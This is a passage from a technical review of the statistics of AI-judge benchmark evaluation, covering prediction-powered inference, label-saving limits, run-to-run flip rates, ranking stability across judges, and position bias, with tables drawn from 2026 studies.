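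PPI can be less accurate than human labels alone when the judge gives numerical scores. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) used PPI to estimate human win rates from 100 human labels. PPI's mean squared error was about 350 times that of the human labels alone, largely because the judges' scores were on the wrong scale. Rescaling the scores to match the human labels removed most of the extra error and improved the ranking of models.

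### The methods on real votes

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that PPI has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples unless the judge is perfect. They then compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes that pitted Claude Opus 4 against each of three other models. Each pair had 414 to 494 votes, and the judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2. In each of 1,000 trials, they used a random 10% of the human votes for calibration and hid the rest.

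| Method | Average width of the 90% interval | How often it contained the true win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge score | Not comparable | From 0% to nearly 100% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76–0.96 | 100% |
| PPI | 0.35–0.44 | Slightly over 90% |
| PPI++ and two equivalent methods | 0.27–0.30 | About 90% |

The uncorrected score had 0% coverage in three of the six cases: GPT-4o-mini comparing Claude with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both judges comparing Claude with Qwen3-235B. People preferred Claude to Qwen 45% of the time, but the error rates Chen and colleagues estimated imply that GPT-4o-mini would give Claude a win rate of about 62% and GPT-5.2 about 56%, so both judges would pick the wrong winner.

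The Rogan–Gladen intervals are valid but too wide to be useful, since they cover most of the range from 0 to 1. Even the best intervals extend about 14 points to either side, and all three true win rates were within 5 points of 50%, so no method could have shown which model people preferred.

The judges also added little. The standard formula gives a 90% interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide for 41 to 49 human votes alone, slightly narrower than the PPI++ intervals. With so few labels and such weak judges, the developer would have done about as well using only the human votes.

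For ratings on a scale, Chen and colleagues recommend learning the average human score that goes with each judge rating. In their simulations, this gave narrower intervals than PPI++ when the relationship between human scores and judge ratings was curved.

### One correction for two models

The Rogan–Gladen correction has an advantage that could make up for its wide intervals: it stays unbiased when the share of correct answers differs between the calibration set and the new test. PPI assumes that the judge's average error is the same in both, but that error depends on how many answers are correct. The judge in the running example overrates a model that is right 50% of the time by 10 points and one that is right 70% of the time by only 2. A developer who calibrates PPI on the weaker model and reuses the result for the stronger one will subtract 8 points too many. Lee and colleagues confirmed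 in simulations that PPI becomes biased in this situation and the Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't.

Estimating sensitivity and specificity once and applying them to every new model works only if the judge errs at the same rates on all of them, which is in doubt. In the earlier example of two equally good models, applying the first model's error rates to both gives corrected scores of 70% and 75%, which widens the false gap from 3 points to 5.

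*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a much larger error in real data. It compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology and mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, where the correct answers are known. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points when Mistral Large is the judge, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Estimate | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
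| True lead | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate for each model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, Gemma was ahead by 4.8 points, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval that clearly excluded zero. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, gave −21.8. The reason is simple algebra. When both models have the same correction, the term 1 − q₀ cancels and the corrected gap is

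(judged score of A − judged score of B) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing the gap between two models by a positive number can't change its sign, so if the raw scores put the wrong model ahead, applying the same correction to both will leave it ahead by a wider margin.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and checking whether the two values differ. This check gave a clear warning in biology, where Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. But passing the check doesn't guarantee that a shared correction is reliable for close models. In mathematics, the values were 0.40 and 0.52, and the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction reported a significant lead for Qwen when the models were practically tied.

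Correcting each model's score separately with PPI++ worked best, but this requires human labels for both models. In biology, the corrected scores put the right model ahead but overstated its lead by about 10 points. Even with twice as many labels, the confidence intervals for both judges excluded the true value.

Another approach is to improve the judge itself. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts the judge's confidence to match human preferences within many groups of answers at once, such as answers from models in the judge's own family. This reduced the differences in error between groups and made the judge's predictions more accurate.

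### How many human labels a judge can save

If every new model needs its own labels, the judge is worth using only if it greatly reduces their number. Dorner and colleagues showed that there is a limit. For pass/fail scores, no unbiased method can reduce the number of human labels by more than a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. PPI++ reaches this limit when judge verdicts are unlimited. In the running example, ρ² is 0.375 and the factor is 1.6, which is why the table above gives 200 labels for PPI++ and 320 for human labels alone.

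Their main theorem concerns new models that may be better than the judge. Write b for the model's true score and AG for the share of answers on which the judge agrees with the true label. Then

if 0.5 ≤ AG ≤ b, then ρ² ≤ 0.5

and the judge can save at most half the labels. For example, if a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge grades 88% of its answers correctly, a developer who would need 1,000 human labels without the judge needs at least 500 with it, even with millions of verdicts.

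High agreement between a judge and the true labels does not guarantee that using the judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a judge passes 90% of its answers at random. The judge will agree with the true labels on 82% of answers and report the right average score, but its verdicts will give no information about which answers are right.

Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU and MT-Bench with models from 2023 and 2024. With pass/fail verdicts, the possible saving in labels stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and on MMLU it was often far lower. Using the judge's degree of confidence instead increased the saving somewhat, but not beyond a factor of two for the strongest models.

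The theorem doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. A detailed rubric might have this effect, since checking whether an answer mentions a particular symptom is easier than making the diagnosis.

It also doesn't cover a typical head-to-head comparison of close models, where the true win rate is about 50% and any useful judge agrees with people more often than that. The general formula still applies. If the judge is equally accurate whichever model people prefer, ρ² is (2AG − 1)², where AG is the judge's rate of agreement with people. An agreement rate of 80% then reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of 1.6, and 90% reduces it by a factor of 2.8. The judge has to agree with people on more than 85% of prompts to save over half the labels.

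*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion for a different task, certifying that a model's failure rate is below a safety limit. The paper compared several methods that combine 100 human labels with 10,000 judge verdicts. All of them were less likely to certify a safe model than a hypothetical test given the judge's exact error rates. Verdicts were plentiful, so the shortfall came from having too few human labels.

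Because of these limits, confirming a small gap takes many human labels. OpenAI's lead on HealthBench, for example, was 1.8 points. If scores were pass/fail, near 50%, and had a correlation of 0.5 between the two models, people would have to grade both models' answers to about 3,000 prompts, or 6,000 answers, for a measured lead of that size to be significant on human labels alone. If using an AI judge halved that number, they would still have to grade 3,000 answers. Rubric scores vary less than pass/fail scores, so the real number is probably lower, but a few hundred labels are unlikely to be enough.

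### Rankings without human labels

Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) proved in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* that a pass/fail judge can rank models without human labels if it has the same error rates for every model and is more likely to pass a correct answer than an incorrect one. The expected score then rises in a straight line with true accuracy, so it puts the models in the right order even though it doesn't equal that accuracy. If a judge's error rates differ only for its own answers, two such judges and at least four models are enough to find the order.

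With three or more score levels, this is no longer true in general, even with unlimited data. Suppose that a judge marks answers as wrong, partly correct or correct, worth 0, 0.5 and 1 points, and gives two models these invented results:

| | Wrong | Partly correct | Correct | Score if the judge is perfect | Score if it marks a quarter of partly correct answers as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
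| Model A | 30% | 20% | 50% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| Model B | 20% | 45% | 35% | 57.5% | 65.0% |

In this example, a perfect judge and a judge that is strict with partly correct answers would produce the same verdicts, and both treat the two models alike. Model A is better if the judge is perfect, but model B is better if the judge is strict, so only outside information can show which model is better.

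Vossler and colleagues therefore calculate rankings under a range of assumptions about the judge and widen the intervals accordingly. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, their 95% intervals for a model's rank contained the true rank 85% of the time, compared with 72% for bootstrap intervals. On Omni-MATH, which allows partial credit, their intervals contained the true rank only 56% of the time when they assumed the judge's errors were equal across models, and 90% of the time when they allowed the errors to differ widely.

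Pairwise comparisons have a related problem. An analyst might try to remove a judge's preference for elaborate answers by adding a term for elaboration to the Bradley–Terry model:

apparent quality = true quality + c × elaboration

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, showed that when each answer has its own unknown quality, the verdicts determine only the left-hand side. Raising c and lowering the assumed true quality of the elaborate answers to match leaves every predicted verdict unchanged. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons gave no more information about c. Software still produces an estimate of c, but only under the assumption that elaborate answers are no better on average.

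They found two solutions. One is to check the correction against a few trusted labels, and ten or more were enough in their tests. The other is to show the judge short and long versions of the same content, which isolates the effect of elaboration. The correction helped five cheaper judges considerably but made no difference for the strongest ones, which lacked the bias.

*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses several judges and estimates how sharply each one distinguishes between models. Giving the sharper judges more weight improved agreement with human preferences. This weighting doesn't help if the sharp judges all favour the same model for the wrong reason.

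### When people disagree

All these corrections treat human labels as the truth, and Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people agree or have a rule for settling disputes. How realistic this is depends on the task. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 answers, and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967, so a judge that differs from such a panel is probably wrong.

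*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, gave graders a harder task, which was to sort what happened to the model's original claim into four categories. Agreement between two people was 0.54 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and agreement between the AI judge and a person was 0.52. By that measure, the judge was about as good as another human. But on the answers where both people agreed, the judge matched them only 45% of the time. With the four categories merged into two, it matched them 85% of the time.

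Some answers have no single right label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that a rater who finds both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable still has to choose one, and that people and AI judges may choose differently in such cases. They compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity. The usual validation methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected when multiple reasonable labels were allowed. They argue that the problem also casts doubt on PPI, because it relies on the same forced choices.

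Supporters of human labels can respond by redefining the goal. If a benchmark is meant to measure how often a typical user would approve of an answer, disagreement among graders is part of the result. PPI can estimate this approval rate without bias if the graders are a random sample of users. The developer can then claim only that those users prefer the new model, not that its answers are more accurate.

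A small group of graders can't support even that claim with much confidence. In Anand's comparison of graders on article summaries, human experts and crowd workers differed more than AI judges did in which systems they favoured. A developer who replaces one AI judge with three doctors may still be measuring those doctors' preferences, and grading more answers won't change that. To confirm a gap of a point or two, the developer needs enough graders as well as enough labels.

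## Whether verdicts and rankings survive a second run or another judge

Repeating a benchmark is the most direct way to measure how much of a score is due to chance. A developer can rerun the same judge on the same answers, collect new answers, change the judge's instructions or use another judge. Studies from 2026 tried all four. Individual verdicts changed often, but rankings changed mainly among models that were nearly tied.

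### Why a judge at temperature zero still varies

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after scoring every possible next token. Even at temperature zero, when it always picks the token with the highest score, the same input can produce different text. This is because computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Cloud services process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. When two tokens have almost the same score, a rounding difference can decide which one the model picks, and all the text after it may differ.

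Ayyagari lists two other likely causes. Some models send each token to only a few of their specialised sub-networks, and the choice can depend on which other requests are in the batch. Providers also spread requests across different hardware. Yorke cites an earlier study in which judges running on local machines at temperature zero did not vary, which fits this explanation.

Small differences between runs have more room to grow when a judge explains its reasoning before giving a verdict. When Yorke reran GPT-4.1 as a judge at temperature zero, outcomes changed on 18% to 21% of prompts if it reasoned first and on 2% to 7% if it gave only a verdict.

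Raising a judge's temperature deliberately adds randomness to its verdicts. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, cite earlier tests in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature zero but as few as 70% at a temperature of 1. In the essay-scoring study *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), using a temperature of 0.7 instead of zero accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeats. Each judge was about equally strict at both temperatures, so the lower one made scores more repeatable but did not correct their bias.

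### Flip rate and Kendall's tau

The flip rate is the chance that two identical runs of a judge give different verdicts on the same answers. For one comparison, it is

flip rate = pairs of runs with different verdicts / all pairs of runs

A comparison's flip rate is the share of pairs of runs that give different verdicts. Ten runs form 45 pairs. If seven runs prefer model A and three prefer model B, 7 × 3 = 21 pairs differ, and the flip rate is 21 / 45, or 47%. If one run disagrees with the other nine, the flip rate is 9 / 45, or 20%. A change from a win to a tie counts as much as a change from a win to a loss. A benchmark's flip rate is the average over all its comparisons, including those where the verdict never changes.

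Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's tau (τ) is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Ten models form 45 pairs, so two rankings that disagree on nine pairs have a tau of (36 − 9) / 45, or 0.6. Unlike Spearman's rank correlation, tau converts directly into the share of reversed pairs, which is (1 − τ) / 2 when there are no ties.

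### Four judges, ten runs each

In September 2026, Ayyagari published a test of how re-runs affect rankings as well as single verdicts. Ten models from Google, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba answered each prompt once, and four judges each evaluated the saved answers ten times. Each run included 5,000 comparisons with the baseline on Arena-Hard and 8,050 on AlpacaEval 2. On MT-Bench, which uses ratings instead of comparisons, a flip means that two runs disagreed about which of two models scored higher or whether they tied.

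| Judge | Arena-Hard flip rate | AlpacaEval 2 flip rate | MT-Bench flip rate, first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | Run stopped early | 14.71% |

Most verdicts never changed across repeated runs. Gemini changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and on those, two runs differed about 40% of the time. More consistent judges changed their verdicts on fewer comparisons, but for every judge on both pairwise benchmarks, two runs differed between 34% and 40% of the time on the comparisons where the verdict changed at least once.

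Haiku's very low flip rates may partly reflect caching, which Ayyagari did not switch off. Caching lets a cloud service return a stored answer instead of running the model again. This would hide flips, so all these rates are lower bounds, and it may have affected some judges more than others. Gemini ran with the smallest reasoning budget the platform allows, which could have made it more or less stable than usual.

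A flip rate of 5% sounds large next to a lead of a point or two, but flips in opposite directions partly cancel. Suppose every verdict is a win or a loss against the baseline, and flips on different prompts are independent. The standard error that the judge's variation adds to the gap between two models is then

SE = √(f / n)

where f is the flip rate and n is the number of prompts. For Gemini on Arena-Hard, this is √(0.0494 / 500), or 1.0 percentage point. In the earlier example of a paired comparison on 500 prompts, the total standard error was 2.24 points, so the judge's variation would account for about a fifth of the variance.

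The rankings were steadier than the verdicts. No model's win rate crossed 50% between runs, and each judge put the same model first in all ten of its runs. With Gemini as the judge, the top three and top five also contained the same models every time. With Sonnet 4.5, two runs put different models in the Arena-Hard top three 51% to 62% of the time, depending on how ties are broken. Sonnet 4.6's top three was stable, but its top five changed between two runs 53% of the time.

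Whether a top set survives a second run seems to depend less on the judge's flip rate than on how close the models on either side of the cut-off are, although Ayyagari attributes these changes to the noisier judges. Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same flip rate on Arena-Hard, and Haiku, the steadiest judge, changed its top five between 36% and 56% of the time because two models were practically tied for fifth place. Even Gemini ranked Llama 4 Maverick ahead of Llama 3.3 70B in only six of ten runs on AlpacaEval 2, where their win rates were 39.6% and 39.3%.

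### The choice of prompts against the judge's variation

Ayyagari also tested how many of the nine neighbouring pairs in each ranking a benchmark could separate. He used a paired bootstrap that drew prompts at random and, for each prompt, one of the ten judge runs. He counted a pair as unresolved if the higher-ranked model stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of 20,000 draws, a slightly more lenient standard than the usual two-sided test at the 5% level. To see where the error came from, he repeated the analysis twice, varying only the prompts and then only the judge runs.

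| Benchmark and judge | Unresolved pairs, prompts vary | Unresolved pairs, judge runs vary | Unresolved pairs, both vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Arena-Hard, Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.6 | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
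| AlpacaEval 2, Haiku 4.5 | 2 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Sonnet 4.5 | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

Between two and seven of the nine pairs were unresolved. The judge's variation alone could leave up to four pairs unresolved, but the choice of prompts nearly always left those same pairs unresolved already. Adding the judge's variation to the prompt error raised the count in only one of seven cases, by one pair. A perfectly repeatable judge would therefore leave almost as many neighbouring pairs unresolved. Like separability, these counts depend on which models are compared. For this pool, Ayyagari concludes that Arena-Hard gaps below 3 points and MT-Bench gaps below 0.2 points don't support a claim that one model is better.

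He still recommends running the judge at least five times for any published result. This is a useful check on stability, but it reduces the margin of error less than using the same number of verdicts on more prompts. In the 500-prompt example, with Gemini's flip rate, five runs would reduce the margin from 4.4 points to 4.0. Judging 2,500 prompts once each would reduce it to 2.0, but someone would have to write the extra prompts and run the models on them.

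### Steady scores and changing outcomes

Yorke found a much higher rate of change in October 2026. Yorke used GPT-4.1 to compare GPT-4.1 mini's answers with those of the baseline, o3-mini, on 500 prompts from Arena-Hard 2.0, then averaged the verdicts from the two answer orders and recorded a win, a tie or a loss for each prompt. Three identical runs on the same day gave GPT-4.1 mini scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but on average 21.2% of prompts changed outcome between two runs.

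Her rate is higher than Ayyagari's partly because she chose two models with nearly equal scores, so more prompts were close calls. Each outcome also combines two verdicts, and a tie in one order with a slight preference in the other counts as a win. Counting such cases as ties lowered the rate only to 19.3%.

Most of the changes were into or out of a tie, and the winner reversed on only 2.0% of prompts. Verdicts changed 43% of the time on prompts that were exactly tied in a separate run, compared with about 5% on prompts where the judge had a strong preference. The changes largely cancelled out in the total score.

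A one-point change in the score can still move a model several places on a crowded leaderboard. Yorke combined each run with Arena-Hard's published results for 27 other models, using the benchmark's own scoring method. GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 in the three runs. Several of its neighbours were within about two points of each other.

She then changed the judge's instructions in three ways and compared the results with the default.

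| Change to the instructions | Change in score | Outcomes that changed | Excess over re-runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the task as coding assistance | +0.5 points | 23.3% | 3.8 points |
| Make accuracy the main criterion | −0.5 points | 26.9% | 6.7 points |
| Ask for a verdict without reasoning | −4.1 points | 41.6% | 28.2 points |

The last column subtracts the average rate of change when Yorke reran each of the two setups unchanged. The rate for the verdict-only instructions was 5.6%, so the excess is 41.6 − (21.2 + 5.6) / 2, or 28.2 points.

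The coding description and the accuracy criterion barely affected the score. The coding description was wrong for the mathematics problems that made up nearly half the prompts, and its small effect came mainly from those. The verdict-only instructions had a much larger effect, raising the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5% and lowering the score from 53.5 to 49.4, which put GPT-4.1 mini slightly behind the baseline instead of slightly ahead. These instructions also left out the step in which the judge first writes its own answer, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause.

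Yorke ran all eight combinations of these changes at least twice, for 17 runs in total. Only 26% of prompts had the same outcome every time. She had no human labels for the prompts, so her results don't show which instructions produced the most accurate verdicts.

### How many repeats settle a verdict

If a single verdict is unreliable, a developer can repeat the comparison and take the majority verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how many repeats this takes. The study used 29 questions, each with one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o, chosen so that both answers were good. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times at a temperature of 1.0, with the answers in random order.

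On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict on the same question. Yagubyan calls this the flip rate, but it differs from Ayyagari's measure. A seven-to-three split counts as 30% on Yagubyan's and 47% on Ayyagari's. The chance that two of Yagubyan's trials disagree must be between 13.6% and about 27%. Some of these disagreements probably arose because the answer order changed.

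The instability was concentrated in about half of the questions, mostly in coding, writing and reasoning. A single verdict matched the majority of all 50 trials 86.6% of the time. Agreement rose to about 90% with three trials and 95% with 11. On the 15 least stable questions, it took 15 trials to reach 90% and more than 50 to reach 95%. At temperature zero, the share of minority verdicts fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

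He calculates that a benchmark with 100 questions would have about 14 wrong outcomes per run, which he considers enough to reverse rankings when models are up to 10 points apart. That is too pessimistic if the errors are independent, because most of them would cancel. In that case, his figures imply that the judge's variation adds a standard error of about 3 points to the win rate with 100 questions, and about 1.5 points with 500.

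Repeating a verdict also doesn't make it more accurate if the judge keeps making the same mistake. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested judges on LLMBar, which has 419 deliberately tricky pairs of answers in which the better one is known. Single verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, were right 46.3% of the time, and the majority of five verdicts was right 48.2% of the time. Norman and colleagues found two judges that scored above 0.95 for consistency between runs, where 1 is perfect, even though both strongly favoured answers in one position.

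### New answers

Yorke, Yagubyan and Ayyagari all kept the models' answers fixed, but a full repeat of a benchmark also collects new answers, which adds another source of variation. Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, measured variation from both the grading and the answers in a Microsoft test of how well AI products understand Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Each product answered 120 questions three times. Three AI judges graded each set of answers three times, checking for 5,414 specific claims in all, and a majority vote decided each claim.

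| Product | Average score | Standard deviation between answer sets | Standard deviation between gradings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 59.35% | 0.45 points | 0.15 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.83% | 0.25 points | 0.15 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.75% | 0.37 points | 0.18 points |

Scores varied 1.6 to 3.1 times as much between answer sets as between gradings of the same set. Shaik and colleagues conclude that developers should pay for more answers before they pay for more grading. The ratios are rough because there were only three answer sets per product. They could also be different on a benchmark where one judge gives an overall preference, because the judges here had a narrow task and voted as a panel, both of which reduce variation between gradings.

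GPT-5.5 Thinking led Claude Opus 4.7 by 2.5 points, and their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. These intervals apply only to the same 120 questions, not to similar questions in general. Shaik and colleagues say the two products share the top tier.

### How few human votes decide first place

Rankings based on human votes can be just as fragile near the top. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for small groups of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. Because trying every possible group would take far too long, they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models' Bradley–Terry ratings, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ratings to confirm the change.

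| Comparisons | Who judged them | Removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Website visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| MT-Bench | AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench | Human experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

The two Chatbot Arena votes were enough to make two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place. In both votes, one of them had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Such upsets have a large influence because the more unexpected a result is, the harder it pulls on a rating, in direct proportion. If the ratings give a model a 95% chance of winning, a loss pulls its rating down 19 times as hard as a win pulls it up.

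Huang and colleagues chose the most influential votes to remove. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader, so the result mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied. MT-Bench's ranking was harder to change, which they attribute to its careful questions and expert graders. It also included only six models, so another model was less likely to score close to the leader.

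Neither human nor AI judgments produced consistently more fragile rankings across the different top sets examined. Sports rankings can be fragile too, as removing 17 of 109,892 professional basketball games changed the top-rated NBA team.

### Another judge

Replacing the judge changed the rankings more than rerunning it did. In Ayyagari's Arena-Hard data, the average tau was between 0.90 and 0.98 for two runs of the same judge, and between 0.42 and 0.87 for different judges.

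| Pair of judges | Tau on Arena-Hard | Tau on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | No data |
| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | No data |
| Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | No data |

A tau of 0.87 means the two judges put about 3 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite order. A tau of 0.64 means about 8 pairs, and 0.42 means about 13. With only ten models, the tau values are imprecise, and the lowest is not significantly different from zero. The disagreements were mostly in the middle of the rankings, where the models were close.

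Part of the disagreement on Arena-Hard may come from incomplete answers. Ayyagari limited the models' answers to 2,048 tokens, which cut off about 13% of them on Arena-Hard, and judges may differ in how harshly they treat an incomplete answer. The limit barely affected AlpacaEval 2, where agreement was higher, but that benchmark has no results from Sonnet 4.6, the judge that differed most from Gemini.

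Ayyagari also checked 15 orderings he expected to hold, based on how developers position their own models, on public leaderboards or on model size. With Gemini as the judge, 12 held in all ten runs. Only eight held in every run with every judge. In three of the other seven, the judges disagreed about the winner. In two, the judges agreed overall, but one judge's verdict changed between runs. In the last two, every judge preferred the model he had expected to lose, in one case possibly because its answers were longer.

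One disputed case compared a new model with its predecessor, as developers often do in their announcements. Gemini ranked Claude Opus 4.5 above Claude Opus 4.1 on Arena-Hard in all ten runs. Haiku did so in five, and the two Sonnet judges in four each. A developer who used only Gemini could have run the benchmark ten times without discovering that the result depended on the judge. But unfinished answers may have influenced this case too.

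Two judges can give similar overall scores while disagreeing on many individual prompts. In May 2026, Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, and the score changed by only 0.2 points, but 38.3% of outcomes changed. Switching to Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 35.0% of outcomes and lowered the score by 4.0 points. When Yorke repeated the GPT-4.1 run in August, about 19% of outcomes differed from those in May.

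In *MÖVE*, a benchmark for German public administration, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) found that scores from three different judges varied two to four times as much as repeated scores from their usual judge, GPT-4o Mini, on samples of 200 answers. Rescaling the scores would not have removed the differences between judges, because the judges also ranked the answers differently. The choice of judge may affect the order of close models. On each of the benchmark's three tasks, between one and seven of the 38 pairs of neighbouring models had confidence intervals that didn't overlap, and Dalerci and colleagues advise readers to treat most of the rankings as broad tiers.

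A larger or newer judge doesn't necessarily give more accurate verdicts. Yang and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 on four sets of answers with known labels. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7%, with a smaller gain on Chatbot Arena votes. No other step within either family produced a significant improvement after they corrected for multiple tests. No judge was best on all four sets.

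They measured accuracy rather than the effect on a leaderboard. Equally accurate judges can still rank models differently, because they may be wrong about different answers. Two judges that are each right on 74% of pairs, about the best result on the Chatbot Arena votes, could disagree on as many as 52% of those pairs.

The broad order of models usually stayed the same under all these changes. Running the same judge again mostly altered verdicts on close calls, and it changed a model's rank only when a neighbour was practically tied with it. New prompts, new answers or a major change to the instructions can move scores enough to reorder models a few points apart. Another judge can also reorder them, even when the prompts and answers stay the same, and re-running the original judge will not reveal this.

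## Whether position, length and self-preference biases cancel in a comparison

Running a judge again averages out its random errors but repeats its consistent preferences, such as those for the first answer shown, for longer answers or for its own writing. Such a preference cancels in a comparison only if it affects both models equally:

measured gap = true gap + (bias towards model A − bias towards model B)

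*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), a paper on the consistency of pairwise judges, cites evidence that judges that agree much less with people can still rank models almost identically, because a consistent bias preserves the models' order. But when the lead is only a point or two, the biases in the two models' scores have to match to within a fraction of a point.

### Position

Position bias exists only in pairwise comparison. To measure it, researchers swap the two answers and check whether the judge still prefers the same one. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) did this for 1,120 pairs of answers and three small judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% of pairs, Qwen3-4B on 44% and Llama 3 8B on 76%. Some of these verdicts might have changed even if the judges had been re-run with the answers in the same order.

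Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* that larger judges have the same problem when the answers are close. Four open models summarised 200 science articles from the Guardian, and four judges compared the summaries in both orders and could not call a tie. Depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt, the same position won both times on 24% to 53% of pairs. The summaries were similar in length and content, and Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they see little difference in quality, which would make the bias worst for close models.

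The favoured position also depended on the layout. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first position in both orders 52 times as often as it chose the second in both. When the article came after the summaries, it chose the second position in both orders 3.6 times as often as the first. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. A correction for position bias measured with one prompt may therefore fail with another.

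Reversed verdicts cancel when they go in opposite directions, so a benchmark score depends on the net effect. Anand measured the net effect of position in a pairwise test against a fixed baseline. Systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answers came first than when they came second. This advantage varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25.

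A benchmark designer can show the answers in a fixed order, a random order or both orders. Suppose two equally good models, A and B, answer 500 prompts, and the judge never calls a tie. On a quarter of the prompts, the judge's choice depends on the order, and one position has the net advantage that Anand measured.

| Order | Expected win rate for A | Standard error | Verdicts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
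| A always first | 54.3% | 2.2 points | 500 |
| Random for each prompt | 50.0% | 2.2 points | 500 |
| Both orders, averaged | 50.0% | 1.9 points | 1,000 |

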